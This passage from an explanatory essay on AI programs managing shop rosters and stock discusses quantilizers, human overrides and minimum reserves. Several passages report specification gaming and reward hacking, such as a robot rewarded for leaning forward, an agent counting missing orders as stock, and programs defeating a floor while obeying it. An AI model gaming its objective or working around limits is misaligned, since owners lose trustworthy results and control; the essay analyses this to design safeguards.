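Another approach is to leave the objective imperfect and limit how far the program pursues it. Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was a researcher.) The program starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as rosters that experienced managers have written. It ranks them by its objective and picks one at random from the best fraction, q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this safer:

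chance that a quantilizer picks an action ≤ ordinary chance of that action ÷ q

Suppose that the roster with the lowest wage bill, out of 1,000 past rosters, leaves a shop so short of staff on a holiday weekend that it would lose 50,000 euros. A program that minimizes wages will always choose that roster. A manager who picks among the 1,000 at random has an expected loss of 50 euros. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 cheapest, so its expected loss is 500 euros, ten times the manager's but a hundredth of the minimizer's. As *Embedded Agency* points out, the quantilizer doesn't have to identify the bad roster.

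The protection weakens when the program decides repeatedly. If it draws a new roster every week, it has about a 41 percent chance of picking the dangerous one at least once in a year, compared with 5 percent for the manager. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Slack is a difficult case for quantilizers because running without it may be ordinary. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 rosters include a spare person and 100 don't. The 100 without one cost the least in wages, so the quantilizer would pick only from those and always remove a reserve that managers kept nine times out of ten. Even if only ten rosters lacked the spare person, it would pick one of them 10 percent of the time. If an airline's planners routinely built rosters with thin margins, the quantilizer would too.

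Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from the real goal. In one, the goal was for a hopping robot to stay up and travel far, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. Quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three tasks. They did clearly better than imitating human players only on the hopping task, and only with a very small q. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

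Developers of language models use a related method that penalizes a model for moving too far from its original behaviour during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward signal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a calculation over five possible outputs. Before any optimization, the true reward was 0.31. Optimizing one flawed proxy first raised it to 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40. With another proxy, whose error lay close to the original behaviour, the true reward fell from the start. Even with a restricted method, it was only 0.04 when the proxy reward was 0.87.

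*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more hopeful result. Under certain conditions, however tight the limit on how much information a proxy can carry about the real goal, some proxy improves on existing performance if the optimizer is restrained enough. The proof doesn't show that an owner's chosen proxy, such as weekly wages, would bring such an improvement.

### Should a person make the final decision?

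In Baek and colleagues' classroom experiment with InventoryBench, 69 participants ordered stock for three clothing items. For each item, the researchers randomly assigned them one of three ways to work with the software. The scores use the same scale as the benchmark.

| Who ordered the stock | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| AI, with the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| AI, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
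| Person, with the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person, with recommendations from the formula and the AI | 0.534 |

People who had the final decision and could read the AI's reasoning did best. Those who gave an AI occasional guidance did no better than the AI alone. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the AI sometimes followed the formula and still counted them as stock on the way. Participants noticed that this part of the buffer did not exist and ordered more to correct for it.

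Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30 to 60 percent of participants, depending on the item, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. They caution that stronger models or better ways to give guidance could narrow or reverse the gap between the two arrangements, and AI has improved since. The participants were volunteers in a class who managed one item at a time, while Alibaba's system sets stock for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. At one minute each, a person would need more than eight years of full-time work to approve them all once.

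People with the power to override a program can also make things worse. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), a car-parts retailer tested letting its merchants override a data-driven tool's decisions. Their changes cut profitability by 5.77 percent overall, though they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. Merchants may judge growing products better than the tool does, because past sales don't predict those products' future sales well.

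A later trial had a better overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare-parts chain adjust the forecast that went into the ordering algorithm. Profitability rose by 4.92 percent compared with full automation. The two trials weren't a direct comparison, but they suggest that people do more good by correcting a program's forecasts than by changing its orders.

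Neither result provides much evidence about reserves for rare events. A merchant who orders extra stock in case a supplier fails will make less profit in any trial where no supplier fails, even if the decision was right.

Overrides can reveal costs that the system's objective leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* studied 19,417 combinations of item and store at five supermarkets, where managers consistently changed the automated order advice. It suggests that managers may do this because their incentives differ from the system's objective or because they think the system is wrong. If many managers make the same change, the owner should find out why before blocking it, because they may be protecting the staff hours they need to unpack deliveries.

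A practical compromise is to have someone set a minimum level for each reserve. The program then makes routine decisions and refers a decision to a person only if it would take a reserve below that minimum.

### Minimum reserves

A *buffer floor* is a minimum reserve that an AI manager may not cut on its own. It requires less information than most of the other designs because the owner only has to choose a rough amount.

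Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on floors. In July 2016, the Australian state of Queensland required medical and surgical wards at 27 public hospitals to average at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night. In *The Lancet*, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that the rule didn't cover. Two years later, the odds of a patient dying within 30 days had fallen by 11 percent at the hospitals with the floor. At the others the odds had risen by 7 percent, which could have been chance. Patients at the hospitals with the floor also had shorter stays and fewer readmissions than they otherwise would have, and the researchers estimated that this saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

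The state didn't choose the hospitals at random, so other differences may explain part of the result. The extra nurses also worked every day instead of waiting for a crisis, so the study supports minimum staffing more than idle reserves. A program required to meet a nurse staffing minimum might also save money elsewhere, for example by cutting porters and clerks and leaving their work to the nurses.

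Banks have a floor that is meant for emergencies. Under the international rules known as Basel III, a large bank normally has to satisfy

liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow in a 30-day crisis ≥ 100 percent

Liquid assets are cash and things the bank can sell quickly, such as government bonds. Suppose a bank would lose 100 million euros in such a crisis and holds 120 million in liquid assets. If it treats 100 percent as a minimum it must always meet, it can use only 20 million when the crisis comes. Goodhart, the economist behind Goodhart's law, compared this to a traveller who arrives late at a station and finds a single taxi. The driver refuses to take the traveller because local rules require one taxi at the station at all times.

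The Basel rules allow banks to go below 100 percent in a crisis, but banks may be afraid to. Investors could take it as a sign of trouble, and a bank can't be sure how its regulator will react or how soon it will have to rebuild the reserve. In a 2021 review, the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, found signs that some banks had acted to protect their ratios during the market turmoil of March 2020.

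A regulator can reduce this fear by releasing a reserve for every bank at once. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut one of its capital requirements, the countercyclical buffer, from 1 percent of risk-weighted assets to zero. (Capital absorbs losses and doesn't provide cash, but the problem of using it is similar.) No bank had to be the first to draw on its reserve. The Bank also said it expected to keep the rate at zero for at least a year, so banks knew they wouldn't have to rebuild immediately.

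The same problem could arise in a shop. If a supervisor expects a reprimand for opening the emergency stock, customers may go without while 200 units sit in the back room. The owner should therefore write down in advance who may release each reserve and how the shop will refill it.

| Reserve | Who sets the floor | Who may release it, and when | How it is refilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units of emergency stock | Owner | Shift supervisor, once a delivery is a day late | 50 extra units in each of the next four deliveries |
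| 12,000 euros in cash | Owner | The program, for wages only; the owner, for anything else | 500 euros a week for 24 weeks |
| A fourth person on Saturdays | Owner | Shift supervisor, who can send that person wherever there is a rush | No refill needed, but the program may not cancel next Saturday's shift |

Whoever sets the minimum level of spare capacity should not be judged mainly on the costs it adds. At the French company WeldingCo, site managers resisted hiring ahead of demand because they were judged mainly on the added cost. The penalty for falling below the minimum also has to be large enough to deter companies. IndiGo's fine for thin roster margins was trivial for an airline of its size.

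The AI manager may use a reserve when the written condition is met, but it may not change that condition or lower the minimum reserve. For a language-model agent, the software that places orders and publishes rosters should enforce these limits. Office agents have broken rules in internal documents far more often than rules in their instructions, and an ordering system can reject a prohibited order even if the agent ignores the rule.

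A program can also defeat the purpose of a floor while obeying it. If an ordering program counts the 200 emergency units as ordinary stock, it will stop ordering the shop's 66 units of safety stock. In a normal busy week, the shop will then have to use some of the emergency stock or, if that isn't allowed, run out. To prevent this, the owner has to exclude the emergency units from the program's count of available stock.

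### Do floors protect waste?

Jensen would probably say that managers will call every comfortable surplus a protected minimum. A minimum that made sense with one unreliable supplier can stay in place long after the firm has found a second. A program that is forbidden to lower the minimum cannot test whether it is too large, so the excess will go unnoticed unless someone checks.

One answer is to give each floor an expiry date. The owner might have to renew the floor every year and state which event it covers, how long that event would last and what the floor costs. If the sensor workshop found a second supplier that could start delivering all 100 sensors it needs each day after a two-day wait, it would need only 200 in stock to cover a stoppage instead of 600, and the floor should come down.

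Reviewers should check whether the risk has changed, not whether anybody used the reserve, because even a valuable reserve can go unused for years. An expired floor should go back to its owner for a decision. If it lapses automatically, a program that minimizes cost may remove the reserve the same night.

Some reserves can be tested directly. The shop could run ten Saturdays with three people and ten with four, choosing at random, and compare sales and queues. That would show whether the fourth person is worth the wage in ordinary weeks. It would show little about the coach party that comes once a year, since each set of ten Saturdays has only about a one-in-five chance of including it.

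For rare events, a drill is more useful. The owner can announce that the main supplier has failed, then check whether the supervisor knows who may open the emergency stock, whether the second supplier answers the phone, and how many of the 200 units are still fit to sell.
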